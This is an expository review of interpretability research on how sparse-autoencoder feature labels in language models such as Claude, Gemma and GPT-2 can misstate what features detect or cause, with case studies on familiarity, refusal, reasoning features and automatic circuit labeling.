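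The "unknown name" features may still have an effect despite this failure. In an invented example, the "can't answer" features receive +3 from the dialogue format and −8 from "known answer". Adding +2 from "unknown name" would leave them at −3, so they would stay inactive. The label can therefore be right about what the "unknown name" features detect and still mislead a reader who assumes that they can turn on the "can't answer" features by themselves. The "unknown name" features seem to become active for any name unless something suppresses them, so "name not yet recognised" may be a more accurate label.

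Lindsey and colleagues report that they generally had to intervene on this circuit at strengths far above the features' normal activations. They conclude that the features and connections they found are only part of the mechanism.

The label "known answer" has a more serious problem, because features with that label can be active when Claude gives a wrong answer. When the researchers asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Claude named a famous paper that he did not write. Several "known answer" and "known entity" features were active, though more weakly than for Michael Jordan, and suppressing them strongly enough led Claude to refuse. When the researchers asked about Josh Batson, who co-wrote the Claude study, none of these features were active and Claude declined to name a paper. Switching them on made Claude invent one.

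In the Karpathy case, the "known answer" features are active even though Claude does not know the answer, so "familiar name" fits better. The circuit would then show Claude guessing from familiarity whether it can answer, without checking whether it has the fact. "On the Biology of a Large Language Model" raises this possibility but keeps the original label, and notes that the features seem to respond to more than names. Both readings were still open when the paper was published.

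Kamath and colleagues found a similar gap between the feature label "correct answer" and the computation behind it. When Claude judged the statement that a banana is yellow, some attention heads responded to a match between "banana" and the stated colour, and others to a mismatch. The researchers had expected Claude to recall the colour of bananas and compare it with the stated one. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in the input to these heads changed Claude's answer from "Yes" to "No". So a "correct answer" feature can become active without the model having produced the correct answer anywhere.

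### Familiarity and refusal in open models

In the Polish Bielik models, internal signs that a name is familiar don't guarantee correct answers about it. Brzezinka (2026), in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, tested four of the models, with 1.5 to 11 billion parameters, on famous, obscure and invented people and places. A simple measure of how concentrated a model's activations were, taken before it began its answer, could separate famous names from invented ones almost perfectly. Yet the models, in order of size, answered correctly every time for only 0, 2, 10 and 19 of 42 famous athletes. More lenient grading raised these counts to 6, 16, 24 and 33.

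The Bielik models also refused only twice in 2,520 responses about athletes. A model can therefore detect that a name is unfamiliar without using that information to decline. The study did not examine individual features, so it supports the distinction between familiarity and knowledge more than it supports any particular label for a feature in Claude.

*Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) describes the closest counterparts to Claude's features, a pair of SAE features in Gemma 2 2B, one of which fires on known entities and the other on unknown ones. Steering the unknown-entity feature made the model decline almost every question about unknown entities, and steering the known-entity feature made it invent facts about a nonexistent player.

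Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, retested both features. They confirmed that the features distinguish known from unknown entities, and that strongly steering the unknown-entity feature makes the model decline to answer 79% of the time, up from 33%. But this steering pushes the feature far beyond any value it takes on unedited prompts. When they set the feature near the top of its natural range at the entity's name, the rate of declining rose by 1.5 percentage points, which is indistinguishable from no change. An extreme value at the same place raised the rate by 12 points.

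They also paired questions about known and unknown entities and copied the feature's value from one to the other. To express the result, they calculated

share transferred = change in declining after copying / natural difference in declining

Copying the unknown-entity feature's value into questions about known entities transferred 12% of the natural 27.7-point difference, or about 3 points. Copying the known-entity feature's value transferred 5%. Neither result was clearly different from zero. In a separate test, setting a refusal direction to a natural value raised refusals by 29 points, so the small transfers do not seem to mean that natural values are always too weak to matter.

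For the known-entity feature, Che and Li compared questions that used different names for the same thing, such as the game "Battlefield Play4Free" and its abbreviation "BFP4F". Using the more common name raised accuracy by 11.2 points. Copying the model's whole state at the name from one version to the other recovered almost all of this gain, while copying only the feature's value recovered none.

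The labels "known entity" and "unknown entity" therefore accurately describe what activates the two features, but there is much less evidence that Gemma answers or declines because of them. This does not settle whether Claude's features cause it to answer or decline, because the researchers steered groups of features in Claude instead of single ones. However, they needed high steering strengths, which is a reason for similar caution.

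Not all models refuse by default either. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, gave Qwen3-1.7B 784 factual questions. The model refused 147 and answered 402 wrongly. All the refusals were on questions about the period after its training cutoff, so they seem to depend on that cue instead of general uncertainty. Kazei concludes that Qwen answers by default and refuses only when something triggers it, the reverse of Claude. Llama 3.2 3B refused 97.5% of the post-cutoff questions it failed to answer correctly, which is closer to Claude's behaviour.

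One Qwen feature is better labeled "say 'As of'" than "can't answer", because it controls how the answer starts more than whether it contains a refusal. It fires on every refusal, so an analyst might choose the second label, but it also fires on 49% of the wrong answers, and it promotes the word "As", which opens the model's usual "As of my knowledge cutoff". Steering it made a refusal opening the most likely continuation on all 30 test questions that Qwen had originally answered wrongly, but only about a third of the complete answers were refusals. Forcing the model to begin with such an opening had much the same result.

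The Claude graph also starts from the first word of an apology, so some of its "can't answer" features could have a similarly limited role. Their examples are evidence against this, since they include corrections and questions about a premise as well as statements of ignorance. It is still uncertain how broadly such a label applies. Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) tested features in Gemma 2 that seemed to show whether a question can be answered, and found in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* that their performance transferred inconsistently between sets of questions. A feature that fires on an unknown athlete may therefore miss a question that is unanswerable for another reason.

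## Labels that failed their controls, 2026

A label can accurately describe what activates a feature and still suggest an effect the feature doesn't have, as with Gemma's "known entity" feature. In a May 2026 audit of GPT-2 small, *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, the label of the most prominent feature was doubtful about both the activation and the effect. Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) returned to the indirect-object task, in which the model must name the person who receives something, and looked for features that are more active when it answers wrongly. The paper describes their first explanation, which they dropped before publishing, and the tests it failed.

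### A feature that fires on failures

A program generated the prompts by filling four sentence templates with common first names, eight places and eight objects, such as "a book", "the flowers" and "the keys". A prompt counted as a success only if the model's first word was the right name. GPT-2 small succeeded on 239 of 300 prompts.

For each prompt, Moghadasi and Ghaderi applied a public SAE with 24,576 features to the activations entering layer 8, and averaged each feature's activation over the last three tokens. They then compared failures with successes using Cohen's d:

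d = (mean activation on failures − mean activation on successes) / pooled standard deviation

Feature 17,491 came first with d = 2.93. By convention, a d of 0.8 is large. The feature's mean activation was 10.28 on the failures and 0.18 on the successes.

Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of features, has two labels for this feature. GPT-3.5 described it as "terms related to encryption and security keys", and GPT-4o-mini as "references to cryptographic keys and key management concepts". GPT-4o-mini's label had an average score of 96 out of 100.

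None of the prompts mention encryption. The feature fired on the 45 prompts whose object was "the keys" and hardly at all on the rest. GPT-2 small failed on 42 of those 45 prompts (93.3%), but on only 19 of the other 255 (7.5%).

Moghadasi and Ghaderi first attributed the model's wrong answer to interference. On their account, GPT-2 small has a direction for the concept of a cryptographic key, and the word "keys" activates it even in a sentence about ordinary keys. This activation then disrupts the circuit that picks the name, so the model gives the wrong one.

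### What the label got wrong

The interference explanation includes one claim about what the feature represents and another about what it does. The first looks wrong even without an experiment, because the feature fires strongly on keys that somebody hands to a friend.

The words that the feature promotes also suggest a wider label. They include "stroke", "chain", "caps" and "binding", which Moghadasi and Ghaderi associate with cryptography but which also complete "keystroke", "keychain", "keycaps" and "keybinding". A feature for the word "key" in any sense would promote these words and fire on the prompts in the audit. On this reading, the label "cryptographic keys" is too narrow, perhaps because the labeling models saw mostly examples about computing.

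The wider label is provisional. Moghadasi and Ghaderi relied on the catalogue's descriptions, which one person interpreted in a single pass. They recommend that anyone repeating the audit read the top-activating examples directly.

Relabeling the feature makes the story much less appealing. A security concept in a sentence about a trip to the store sounds like it could confuse a model, but it is unremarkable for a "key" feature to fire on "keys", and this doesn't explain why keys would cause more trouble than a book.

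### Three controls

To test the second claim, that the feature causes the failures, Moghadasi and Ghaderi subtracted the feature's contribution from the activations at every token of the 45 "keys" prompts and ran the model again. If the feature caused the failures, accuracy should have risen from 6.7% towards the level on the other prompts. Instead it fell to 4.4%, from three correct answers to two. Accuracy on the other 255 prompts did not change.

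The ablation result would have been evidence against the causal claim whatever the feature's label. If the catalogue had described the feature as "the word 'key'", the researchers could still have suspected that it caused the failures, and ablating it would have given the same result. If accuracy had recovered, the feature would have mattered to the answer but could still have had nothing to do with cryptography.

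For the second control, they trained simple classifiers to predict which prompts the model would fail. They scored them by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen failure gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen success:

| Information given to the classifier | AUC |
|---|---|
| Feature 17,491 alone | 0.839 |
| Top 10 features | 0.837 |
| Top 100 features | 0.927 |
| All 24,576 features | 0.933 |
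| Raw activations, without the SAE | 0.929 |

The raw activations predicted failure as well as the features did, so the SAE made the signal easier to name but did not add to it. This comparison is weak evidence about causes, since the SAE computes its features from those same activations.

The score for the single feature is more revealing. A rule that predicts failure whenever the prompt contains "keys" would flag 42 of the 61 failures and 3 of the 239 successes. Its AUC would be

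½ × (1 + 42/61 − 3/239) = 0.838

which is almost exactly the feature's score. For predicting failure, feature 17,491 was therefore no more useful than a search for the word "keys". The next nine features added nothing, and they presumably track the same word.

The third control repeated the audit on five random samples of prompts, including the original one. The failure rate on "keys" prompts stayed between 75.0% and 93.3%, so the problem with the word is real. But feature 17,491 ranked first only in the original sample, while feature 7,536 ranked first in two others and features 19,149 and 10,960 in one each. All three were in the original top five, with d between 2.78 and 2.90, so small differences between samples were enough to reorder them. A researcher who had started with another sample would have based the explanation on a different feature, with a different label.

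### What might explain the failures

Moghadasi and Ghaderi leave three explanations open. The model may have gone wrong before layer 8, in which case the feature only registers that the prompt contains "keys". Several features may share the causal role, so removing one makes no difference. Or intervening at an earlier layer might work. An error before layer 8 is plausible because Kissane and colleagues, in earlier work on this task, found the signal about the repeated name in layers 5 and 6.

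The result could also depend on the choice of SAE. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) covers features that fire on one word and its variants, in models including GPT-2 small. With one family of SAEs, removing such a feature can destroy the model's prediction of the word, but with another, the model recovers almost immediately. One ablation with one SAE therefore can't rule out that a representation of "keys" contributes to the failures.

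A difference in scoring may be a simpler explanation. Wang and colleagues only checked whether the right name scored above the wrong one, which it nearly always did, whereas the audit counts any word other than the right name as a failure. After "the keys to", GPT-2 small may often write "the", as in "the keys to the car", instead of a name. The circuit that chooses between the names could then be working normally, and there would be no interference to explain. Comparing the two names' scores on the 45 prompts would test this.

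A label can also seem right because it fits what researchers expect. Feature 10,036 was more active on successes than on failures (d = −1.01), and its catalogue label describes granting or offering something to others. Moghadasi and Ghaderi take this as modest support for the known circuit, since the task is about giving. But they did not run the ablation on this feature, and its activity may differ between the groups partly because the failures contain so many "keys" prompts.

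### The case for "reasoning" features

The word "keys" was easy to spot because it appeared in only one of the seven prompts. Confusion between a word and a concept is harder to notice when the two nearly always occur together, as "wait" and a change of mind do in the long reasoning that some models write before they answer.

Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, looked for features behind this kind of reasoning in a Llama model with 8 billion parameters that had been trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1. They started from ten words typical of reasoning texts, of the kind of "perhaps", "however" and "alternatively". They scored each feature by how active it is near those words:

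ReasonScore = (share of activity near the words) × H^0.7 − (share of activity elsewhere)

A feature's share is its average activation divided by the total for all features. "Near" means from two tokens before a word to three after it. H is 1 for a feature that is equally active around all ten words and 0 for one that responds to a single word.

The researchers read examples for the 200 highest-scoring features and kept 46, which they labeled as uncertainty, exploration or reflection. They then amplified the most promising features while the model solved problems. Amplifying one raised the number of correct answers on AIME 2024, a 30-problem mathematics competition, from 16 to 20 (53.3% to 66.7%). Amplifying another lengthened the reasoning on a larger set of mathematics problems by 20.5%.

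The score can't distinguish a feature for doubt from a feature for doubt-related words, since both would be active around the ten words. H guards against features tied to one word, but not features tied to a group of similar words.

### Inserting the words without the reasoning

Ma, Liang and colleagues later tested labels of this kind in six open models, in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026). For each combination of model, layer and type of reasoning text, they chose the 100 features whose activation differed most between reasoning texts and general web text. This is a common way to find "reasoning" features, but Galichin and colleagues used a different one.

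Next they found the tokens that activated each feature most strongly and inserted a few into ordinary text, typically three in a 64-token passage, for example at the start or in place of random words. A feature that represents reasoning should respond little to this, because the passage still contains no reasoning. They tried eight ways of inserting the tokens and kept the largest effect, again measured by Cohen's d.

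In the 14 main runs, between 45% and 90% of the features responded to the inserted tokens. These figures include small effects, from d = 0.2. The share with a large effect, of at least 0.8, ranged from 23% to 66%. The table shows some of the runs, including two from the additional models:

| Model and layer | Reasoning text | Large effect | Any effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B, layer 22 | Mathematics | 23% | 45% |
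| Gemma-3-4B, layer 22 | Mathematics | 63% | 90% |
| DeepSeek-R1 Llama 8B, layer 19 | Mathematics | 46% | 77% |
| DeepSeek-R1 Llama 8B, layer 19 | General questions | 25% | 59% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 16 | Mathematics | 37% | 83% |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 13 | General questions | 1% | 43% |

The DeepSeek rows use the SAE that Galichin and colleagues trained. But Ma and colleagues selected features from it by their own method, so these percentages don't show how many of the 46 labeled features would fail.

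Inserted tokens can also activate a correctly labeled feature. "Perhaps" expresses uncertainty even in a cookery text, so a genuine uncertainty feature might well respond to it there. The test shows that a few words are enough to raise a feature's activation, but Ma and colleagues needed another test to find out whether the feature also responds to reasoning without those words.

### Rewriting the reasoning without the words

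The researchers took up to 20 features per run that had not responded to inserted tokens and gave each to another language model, Gemini 3 Pro. Gemini proposed what the feature might detect, then wrote two kinds of counterexample: texts without reasoning that should still activate the feature, and paraphrases of reasoning texts that should leave it inactive. A text without reasoning counted if it reached at least 50% of the feature's highest activation on the original reasoning texts, and a paraphrase counted if it stayed below 5% of that maximum.

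Gemini classified none of the 248 features in the main runs as a genuine reasoning feature. Many were better described as style detectors. Feature 163 in Gemma-3-4B fired on both a passage planning an explanation of attention mechanisms and a travel text that began "To reach the ancient temple ruins, tourists first need to". Its new label describes a sentence pattern in which a goal leads to a sequence of necessary steps.

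Feature 14,872 fired on a worked solution to sharing 17 candies between two children. It stayed inactive on a paraphrase with the same division and remainder but without phrases like "I should" and "I need to". It fired on instructions for assembling a bookshelf that used those phrases. The label "first-person planning language" fits all three results, unlike "division" or "mathematical reasoning".

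Some of the other counterexamples are less convincing. The study counts working out which board belongs at the bottom of a bookshelf as non-reasoning, but it is arguably a simple form of reasoning. For feature 491, one supposed paraphrase is a single statement that context helps AI systems interpret ambiguous questions. It keeps the topic but none of the reasoning steps, so a real reasoning feature should be inactive there too.

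The search also ran for up to ten rounds, with five candidates of each kind per round. It is hard to know how many well-established labels would hold up under the same search. The evidence against the claim that any of these features tracks reasoning in general is therefore stronger than the evidence against narrower labels such as "planning steps".

### Why an SAE might prefer the words

Ma and colleagues offer a mathematical reason to expect this result. Suppose that the activation during reasoning is

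h = a·v + b·g

where v is a fixed direction for a recurring cue such as "wait", and g is the rest of the reasoning, which varies from text to text and spreads over many directions. An SAE with a standard sparsity penalty λ in effect shrinks every component by λ/2 and sets to zero any that are smaller than that. The cue has one large component and survives. The remainder has many small ones, and most of them disappear.

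For example, let a = b = 1 and λ = 0.4, with g spread evenly over 100 directions. The cue shrinks from 1 to 0.8 and keeps 64% of its squared length. A typical component of g is 0.1, below the cutoff of 0.2, so g keeps about 1% of its squared length. This happens even though the SAE has a feature for every direction involved.

Unlike in absorption, no other feature takes over the lost information. The SAE drops it because it is spread too thinly. The argument depends on the assumption that reasoning has no stable direction of its own. If backtracking always used the same direction, for example, an SAE could keep it as easily as the word "wait".

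*Beyond Token Scale* (2026) gives some evidence that the limitation is in ordinary SAEs, not in the model's activations. It compares SAEs that work on single tokens with SAEs that work on longer chunks of text. After cue words such as "wait" were removed, a chunk-level SAE still detected 66% of backtracking passages, while both token-level SAEs detected under 5%.

### What steering can and can't settle

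The improvements that Galichin and colleagues got by amplifying features do not refute the criticism, because amplifying a feature that merely promotes "wait" could also improve a model's answers. The model might write "wait" more often and then check its work more. Ma and colleagues make this argument, and the survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) likewise treats control over a model's reasoning and the meaning of a feature as separate questions.

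The steering experiment by Ma and colleagues is no more decisive. They amplified three features in Gemma-3-12B and describe the resulting changes as minimal or negative. Amplifying one feature left the AIME score at 26.7%, but amplifying another cut the score on a set of difficult science questions from 37.9% to 13.6%. This drop shows that the amplification disrupted the model, which can happen whatever the feature represents.

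A comparison of models gives better evidence for the original labels. Galichin and colleagues checked whether the 46 features also appear in SAEs for the base model, before its training on reasoning. Only 4% of the features appeared when that model processed the reasoning texts. In SAEs adapted to both the reasoning model and the reasoning texts, 51% or 60% appeared, depending on the order of the two adaptations. If the features only detected words, more of them should have appeared in the base model when it processed those words. However, the comparison would miss any feature whose direction shifted during training, so the base model may have contained some word detectors that went unrecognised.

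*Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns* (2025) also suggests that some features play a role in reasoning. It reports that changing features that are active just before a model writes "wait" affects how the model reasons as well as whether it writes the word. A feature that is active before "wait" appears can't be a response to that occurrence of the word, though it could still respond to earlier phrases.

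Galichin and colleagues do not seem to have published a direct reply to Ma and colleagues. Running the insertion and paraphrase tests on Galichin and colleagues' 46 features would address the disagreement most directly. Until someone does, "active around words of doubt" is a safer feature label than "uncertainty". In a circuit, that label would support the conclusion that the model writes in a hesitant style, but not that it has detected a possible mistake.

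### No withdrawn attribution graph so far

There is no known case of a published attribution-graph study whose authors withdrew its main conclusion after relabeling one feature. The explanation that Moghadasi and Ghaderi dropped comes close, but it was unpublished and was based on comparing activations, not on an attribution graph.

The absence of such a case is only weak evidence that the published labels are right. Outside researchers can read the top-activating examples and promoted words for features in the published Claude graphs, but they can't test the labels with new interventions because they have no access to the model. The follow-up studies on open models examined other features. Teams can also correct mistakes in their own graphs before publication, as Anthropic's researchers did with the 6-plus-9 feature, and readers learn about those mistakes only if the team mentions them.

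## Automatic labeling of whole circuits, 2025 and 2026

An experienced researcher needs about two hours to interpret the graph for one prompt by hand, according to an estimate quoted in *Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting*. Since 2025, several teams have built systems that can label hundreds of graphs automatically, so researchers can count how often a label correctly predicts the effect of an intervention. None of these systems has overturned a published circuit. They propose labels, sometimes to replace those in a public catalogue, and the teams' own tests show where the proposed labels fail.

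### Testing each feature on varied prompts

Giuseppe Birardi introduced probe prompting in 2025 and tested it much more thoroughly with Gonçalo Paulo in a revision of June 2026. A feature's activity on one prompt usually fits several labels, and the method uses variations of the prompt to choose between them:

1. It builds an attribution graph and keeps the features that together carry 95% of the influence, usually 200 to 700 of them.
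2. A language model lists the concepts in the prompt and writes four or five short test prompts about them, such as "A city in Texas, USA is Dallas".
3. The method records how strongly each feature fires on every token of these test prompts.
4. Fixed rules give each feature a role and a name. Features with the same role and name form a supernode.

The rules run in a set order, and the first one that fits decides the role:

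| Role | Main condition | Example of a name |
|---|---|---|
| Detector of one word | Peaks on the same word in at least 80% of the test prompts | "iPhone" |
| Say X | Peaks on function words such as "is", in layer 7 or later | "Say (Austin)" |
| Relationship | Activity spread over much of the sentence | "(capital) related" |
| Concept | Peaks mainly on content words, or sits in the earliest layers | "Hopper" |

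To measure how widely a feature's activity is spread, the method calculates

concentration = (highest activation − mean activation) / highest activation

and treats a median below 0.45 as a relationship. One feature fires on every word of "The capital city of Delaware is Dover", with a peak of 51.1 and a mean of 36.0. Its concentration is 0.30, so it counts as "(capital) related".

The "say X" rule matters most at the end of a prompt. The Dallas prompt ends in "is", so every feature active at that position fires on "is". One feature in layer 20 could therefore be mistaken for a detector of that word, which would mean it only registers the prompt's grammar. In the test prompts, it activated most strongly on an "is" directly before "capital", so the rules labeled it "Say (capital)", which gives it a role in producing the answer.

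This evidence is indirect because the rule takes the name from a nearby content word without checking which words the feature promotes. The name can therefore be slightly off. In a graph about the founder of the company behind Oracle Database, the rule named one feature "Say (founder)". The feature fires weakly, at 2.3 to 3.1, on "is" in three test prompts, two of which continue with the word "founder". It fires at 22.4 on the original prompt, which ends in "founded by" and should be followed by a person's name, so "Say a founder's name" would fit that prompt better.

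An early account of *Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting* also describes how the method changed Neuronpedia's automatic label for a feature in the Dallas graph from "AssemblyCulture" to "(texas) related". Birardi supports the new label with a Texas government document on which the feature fires strongly. This evidence is weak, since a feature for government documents in general could fire there too.

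The test prompts for one graph all concern the same state, which can make labels too narrow. The Dallas graph shares 148 features with the graph for Oakland, California, and 119 of them have the same label in both. But 15 features change from "Say (Austin)" in the Dallas graph to "Say (Sacramento)" in the Oakland graph, and four change from "Texas" to "California". Birardi and Paulo count these changes as appropriate because each label suits its own prompt. But a feature that is active for both states can't by itself identify the state. "State" would be a safer label for those four, but an analyst who had seen only the Dallas graph would have no reason to choose it.

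### 44,596 swaps

The 2025 version had no causal tests. The revision reports 44,596 runs of a swap experiment on the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B, similar to the one in which Anthropic replaced "Texas" with "California". For the prompt "The capital of the state containing Fort Wayne is", the researchers suppressed the labeled features for Indiana and amplified those from a Minnesota graph. The answer changed from "Indianapolis" to "St", the start of "St. Paul". A swap counts as successful if the new answer appears in roughly the next ten tokens.

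The main results cover four kinds of question: capitals of US states, authors of books, founders of companies and first names of painters. Each question has an input, an intermediate step and an answer. In the capitals questions, for example, these are a city, its state and the state's capital. The researchers tried all seven combinations of these three groups and kept the best one for each pair.

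They compared the labeled features with two controls. One used random features from outside the labeled groups, with the same number in each layer. The other took the features with the highest node influence until their total influence matched that of the labeled set. The table gives success rates after the researchers had tuned the strength of each intervention:

| Question | Labeled, all three groups | Labeled, best combination | Random features | Chosen by influence |
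|---|---|---|---|---|
| US states | 43.1% | 72.8% | 0.7% | 4.2% |
| Books | 15.6% | 77.8% | 0.0% | 4.4% |
| Products | 25.8% | 41.7% | 7.6% | 1.1% |
| Paintings | 11.1% | 18.9% | 1.1% | 7.1% |

The 72.8% rate makes the labels look better than they are, because it is the best result from seven combinations and no such selection was made for the controls. At the default strength with all three groups, the rate was 31.4%. For US states, the fairest comparison is between 43.1% and the two controls, and the gap is still very large. For paintings, the gap is small, and the influence control covered only 56 of the 90 pairs.

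Some of the paper's figures also conflict. It gives the best result for products as both 41.7% and 50.0%. In one table, random features on US states succeed 4.6% of the time before tuning, which is hard to reconcile with 0.7% after tuning. Neither discrepancy would change the conclusion for US states.

The poor results for influence suggest that it is a weak guide to which labels to check. A feature can have a large effect on the answer without carrying information about which answer to give. In one swap, from the founder of Alibaba to the founder of Facebook, amplifying the ten most influential features produced a fragment of computer code. Only amplifying the full set of 67 labeled features produced "Mark Zuckerberg".

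Averaged over the four kinds of question, swaps using only intermediate features succeeded 28.5% of the time, compared with 24.7% for answer features and 4.8% for input features. Leaving out the input features usually raised the success rate. Birardi and Paulo put the gain at 14 to 33 percentage points, but their detailed tables show gains of 12 points for states, 61 for books and 11 for products, and a loss of 2 for paintings. A likely reason for the gains is that the prompt still names the original city, so amplifying features for a different city conflicts with the prompt.

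### Removing an answer and producing a new one

Random features often made the original answer disappear. At the default strength, they did so in 83.4% of swaps between US states, compared with 92.8% for labeled features. For the other questions, they did so more often than labeled features: 88.1% against 64.4% for books, 87.4% against 64.4% for products, and 74.4% against 37.8% for paintings.

If an analyst suppresses a group of features and the answer goes away, this only weakly supports the group's label, since disturbing enough of the model would probably have had the same effect. Amplifying features to make the model give a particular new answer is a much harder test, because those features have to carry the information for that answer.

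The harder test also exposed wrong labels that suppression alone would not have revealed. In one swap, Birardi and Paulo tried to replace the founder of Microsoft with Palmer Luckey, the founder of Oculus, by changing only the "company" features. The original answer disappeared, but the next word became "Rift", an Oculus headset, with a probability of about 55%. The "company" features apparently represented the product. In another swap, amplifying the "Kansas" group produced "Kansas is Hutchinson". Hutchinson is a city in Kansas but not the capital, so Birardi and Paulo conclude that the group represented Kansas cities.

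### Automatic and human labels for the Dallas graph

For the Dallas graph, Birardi and Paulo could compare their labels with a public set in which a person had sorted 22 features into five groups. They took prompts about the other 49 states and tried to turn each answer into "Austin":

| Features amplified | States switched to "Austin" | Features per swap |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic labels | 40 of 49 | 96.5 |
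| Human labels | 38 of 49 | 4.0 |
| 100 most influential | 6 of 49 | 100 |
| 21 most influential | 3 of 49 | 21 |
| Human-chosen features with shuffled labels | 0 of 49 | 3.4 |

A difference of two states is too small to favour either method. But swaps based on the human labels needed only about four features each, and less amplification, so the person seems to have picked out the important features more precisely.

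The last row is close to a direct test of relabeling. The 22 features stayed the same and only their labels changed places, so the procedure amplified the wrong features, and every swap failed. The features it picked had less than a third of the influence of those picked with the correct labels, which may also explain part of the failure. The comparison covers only the amplified features, because the automatic labels determined which features to suppress in every row.

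In an earlier run, the researchers sorted the most influential features by their automatic labels and tried the seven combinations. Between 63% and 82% of the states switched, compared with 2% to 12% when they used the same features without labels. The labels may have helped the researchers choose among these features, but making seven attempts instead of one would also raise the rate.

### Grouping written descriptions

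Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, tried a simpler approach that needs no test prompts. They gave GPT-5 mini five top-activating examples for each feature in a Gemma-2-2B graph, along with the tokens the feature promotes and suppresses, and had it write a short description. The same model then read the 50 most influential descriptions and sorted them into named groups. It added the remaining features in batches of 50, and finally merged, renamed or dropped groups. Labeling a graph with 40 to 80 features costs about five cents, and labeling one with about 585 features costs about 60 cents.

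To prevent some familiar errors, the instructions require the model to distinguish among features for X, "say X" features, and features that suppress X, and to discard grammatical features unless they are central to the prompt. If the model applied the rule about grammatical features too strictly, it would remove the features for singular and plural nouns from a circuit like Pythia's for subject–verb agreement.

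Patel and colleagues compared the results with human work on 15 graphs that people had already annotated. They wrote a description of each group and tested whether a language model could use it to pick the group's member from ten feature descriptions and, in a second test, to identify which five of ten texts activate the group's features.

| Groups | Member found | Texts found |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 66.6% | 81.8% |
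| Automatic, 50 most influential features | 80.8% | 81.7% |
| Automatic, 100 most influential features | 83.1% | 82.1% |
| Automatic, all features | 93.4% | 83.2% |
| Random groups | 22.1% | 54.7% |
| Guessing | 10% | 50% |

The automatic groups did better only on the first test, which favors them because it uses the same kind of descriptions that the system uses to form its groups. A person may group two features because of their place in the graph, even if their descriptions have little in common. On the second test, human and automatic groups were about equal. The ranking was much the same when two other language models took the tests.

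### The middle step in 100 capitals prompts

Patel and colleagues then annotated 100 prompts like the one about Dallas, half of them about US states and half about other countries. The system found a group for the intermediate state or country in 97 cases. In two others it missed relevant features that were in the pruned graph, and in one the pruned graph contained no such features.

That is a high rate for the label on which the two-step explanation depends. But GPT-5 mini's labeling input included the prompt and the most likely answers. A model given "Dallas" and "Austin" can infer that "Texas" should appear, just as a human analyst can. The instructions require group names to come from the feature descriptions, but Patel and colleagues did not repeat the test with the prompt hidden.

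They did check the groups by intervention. Suppressing the intermediate group lowered the probability of the correct answer, and doubling its activation raised it, even on prompts the model had got wrong. The increase is better evidence than the drop, since Birardi and Paulo's random features could also remove an answer.

Whether the middle step shows up also depends on the units used in the analysis. When Patel and colleagues repeated the analysis with the model's own neurons, the system could group only 21.6% of them, compared with 60.2% of the transcoder features. For the question about the capital of the state containing Burlington, the transcoder graph had a "Vermont" group and the neuron graph did not. As with absorption, the missing group could make the answer look memorised, when the neurons may just have been too hard to describe.

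### Good scores for uninformative labels

The same system labeled arithmetic circuits poorly, even though its scores were good. Patel and colleagues annotated about 200 addition prompts, which gave 1,885 groups. Only 12 of the group names, under 1%, described an arithmetic mechanism, such as Claude's separate path for the last digit. About 65% named something visible in the prompt, such as "plus sign" or a particular digit, and 29% were of the "say a number" type.

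On a sample of 20 of these graphs, the language model still found the right member 87% of the time and the right texts 70% of the time. Patel and colleagues conclude that the tests measure whether a group is coherent, and that a coherent group may reveal nothing about how the model works.

A label can pass the test without describing what the features compute. Suppose a group contains Claude's 6-plus-9 feature, whose examples include tables, prices and journal citations. The descriptions "numbers in tables and references" and "a 6 plus a 9" could both distinguish those texts from passages about other subjects. Both would score well, but only the second describes a step in the addition. To tell them apart, the test would need texts that contain similar numbers but call for a different sum. The test instead takes its wrong options from features in the same graph that the system left ungrouped,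 and many of these are easy to reject.

A correct label can also fit more than one explanation. Patel and colleagues used their system to search 1,000 graphs of Wikipedia sentences for interesting cases. One sentence read "Soon after leaving the city, the highway begins to follow the North", and Gemma continued with "Fork". Feature groups related to rivers were active, although the text had not mentioned water, and the model then wrote "Fork of the Flathead River". The researchers suggest that the model was planning ahead, but "North Fork" is a common river name, so the features may only reflect the meaning of "Fork". As with Claude's "rabbit", deciding between these explanations would require interventions, which the search did not include.

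### Describing neurons by their causes and effects

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, labeled neurons in Llama 3.1 8B by tracing what activates them and what they contribute to the output. For a neuron with activation m, they calculate

input attribution of token i = xᵢ · (∂m/∂xᵢ)

output contribution to word j = m × (∂yⱼ/∂m)

where xᵢ is the vector for an input token and yⱼ is the logit of a possible next word. The derivatives come from a simplified version of the model, much as in other attribution graphs. As an invented example, take a neuron with an activation of 2. If each unit raises the logit of "Austin" by 0.5 and lowers that of "Texas" by 0.25, the neuron contributes +1 to "Austin" and −0.5 to "Texas".

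These measurements cover more than the token where a neuron fires. Arora and colleagues found that the eight preceding tokens explain a neuron's activity well only in the first three layers. In the first layer, the neuron that contributes most to the next word is at an earlier token more than half the time.

ADAG then groups neurons that have similar causes and similar effects. If a is the similarity of two neurons' input attributions and b is the similarity of their output contributions, with negative values set to zero, their overall similarity on a prompt is

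2ab / (a + b)

Two neurons with a = 0.9 and b = 0.3 score 0.45. If two neurons respond to the same words but push the output in opposite directions, b and the score are both zero. This protects against labels with the wrong sign. With 16 clusters on the capitals prompts, 0.1% of the pairs within a cluster had completely opposite effects on the output, compared with 14.4% for a standard clustering method.

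In ADAG, one language model writes separate descriptions of each cluster's inputs and outputs. A second model predicts the measured values from each description alone, and the description's score is the correlation between the predicted and measured values. ADAG keeps the best-scoring descriptions, and another model condenses them into a label of one to three words.

### Human and automatic descriptions in ADAG

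For comparison, Arora and colleagues had one expert annotator describe eight groups from the Dallas circuit, using the same evidence as the language model. The average correlations for inputs were almost equal, at 0.779 for the human and 0.774 for the model, but for outputs the model scored 0.812 and the human 0.648.

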